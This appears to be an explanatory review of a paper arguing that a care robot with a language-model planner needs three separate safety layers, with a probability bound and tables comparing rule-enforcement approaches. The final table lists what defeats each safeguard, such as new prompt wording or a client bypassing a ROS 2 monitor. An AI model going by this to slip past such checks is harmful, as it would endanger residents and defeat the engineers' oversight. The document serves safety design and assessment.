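Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer can make a robot with a language-model planner safe. Their reason is that the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods:

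| Time of the check | Information available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot observes its surroundings | instruction and policies | reject a plan that enters a room during a rest period |
| After observation, before movement | estimated state of the surroundings | skip Room 15 during a medical procedure, and drive slowly in a dark corridor |
| During movement | position, speed and forces | stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

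Each layer makes an assumption and gives a guarantee. The layer that controls movement, for example, assumes that the layer above has confirmed the robot may operate in this corridor. If the layers fulfil their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers at 99% each therefore guarantee only 97% together, because each covers a different kind of danger and cannot back up the others. For example, even an excellent collision sensor does not stop the robot from waking a resident.

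The argument about timing is convincing. Checking a plan can't establish whether the arm will unfold after the robot has driven two metres. A motor controller could stop the robot if that happened, but it can't detect that the user meant a different kitchen.

It is less clear that the robot needs three separate layers. One program could receive the instruction, the sensor data and the motor commands, and run a check at each stage. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the three layers internally. But if layers inside one program count, almost any working system supports the claim. Their stronger reason for separating the layers is that engineers can then measure and audit them one at a time.

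A single rule may also need only one layer. An interlock that cuts power to the wheels while the arm is extended enforces "arm folded while driving" without using any information about the user's intention. A team can therefore enforce one precondition without building the full architecture, though this doesn't refute the claim, which concerns the robot's safety as a whole.

The researchers also discuss layers that use the same language model and fail together. The lower bound above still holds in that case because it does not assume that the layers fail independently. Shared errors become dangerous when a team treats one layer as a backup for another, as with two detectors that look for people in the same image.

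The weakest part of Bensalem and colleagues' theoretical argument is its numbers, which are illustrative probabilities. They acknowledge that the benchmark results they cite are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly. When the model changes, engineers have to estimate the probabilities again. A joint-angle check keeps its conditional guarantee after such a change, but a layer that interprets the user's intention has to be tested again.

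The approaches differ in what an assessor, the person who judges whether the robot is safe enough to use, can examine:

| Approach | Who or what evaluates the rule | When | What defeats it | Evidence an assessor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level rule | the planning model | while it writes a plan or call | a new model, wording or situation, or too many rules | the text, and test results for that model and prompt |
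| Gate with a learned judge | a separate model | before a task, plan or action | misjudged scenes, errors shared with the planner | the policy, thresholds, logged verdicts and measured error rates |
| Generated rule with a formal check | an automaton or ordinary code | before a plan or action, sometimes also after it | an overlooked hazard, a wrong formula or an incorrect map | each generated formula or contract, the templates and the log |
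| Condition node | the behavior tree | at the start, or at every tick in a reactive sequence | a call outside the branch, the wrong node type or a false pass | the tree, the predicate's code, proofs and fault tests |
| ROS 2 monitor that can reject calls | the oracle | when a request arrives | a client that bypasses it, old data or a missing rule | the formula, launch files and logged verdicts |
| Safety executive or interlock | code or wiring near the motors | at every command or continuously | a hazard its sensors can't measure, or a late reaction | limits, sensor data, timing tests and any certificate |
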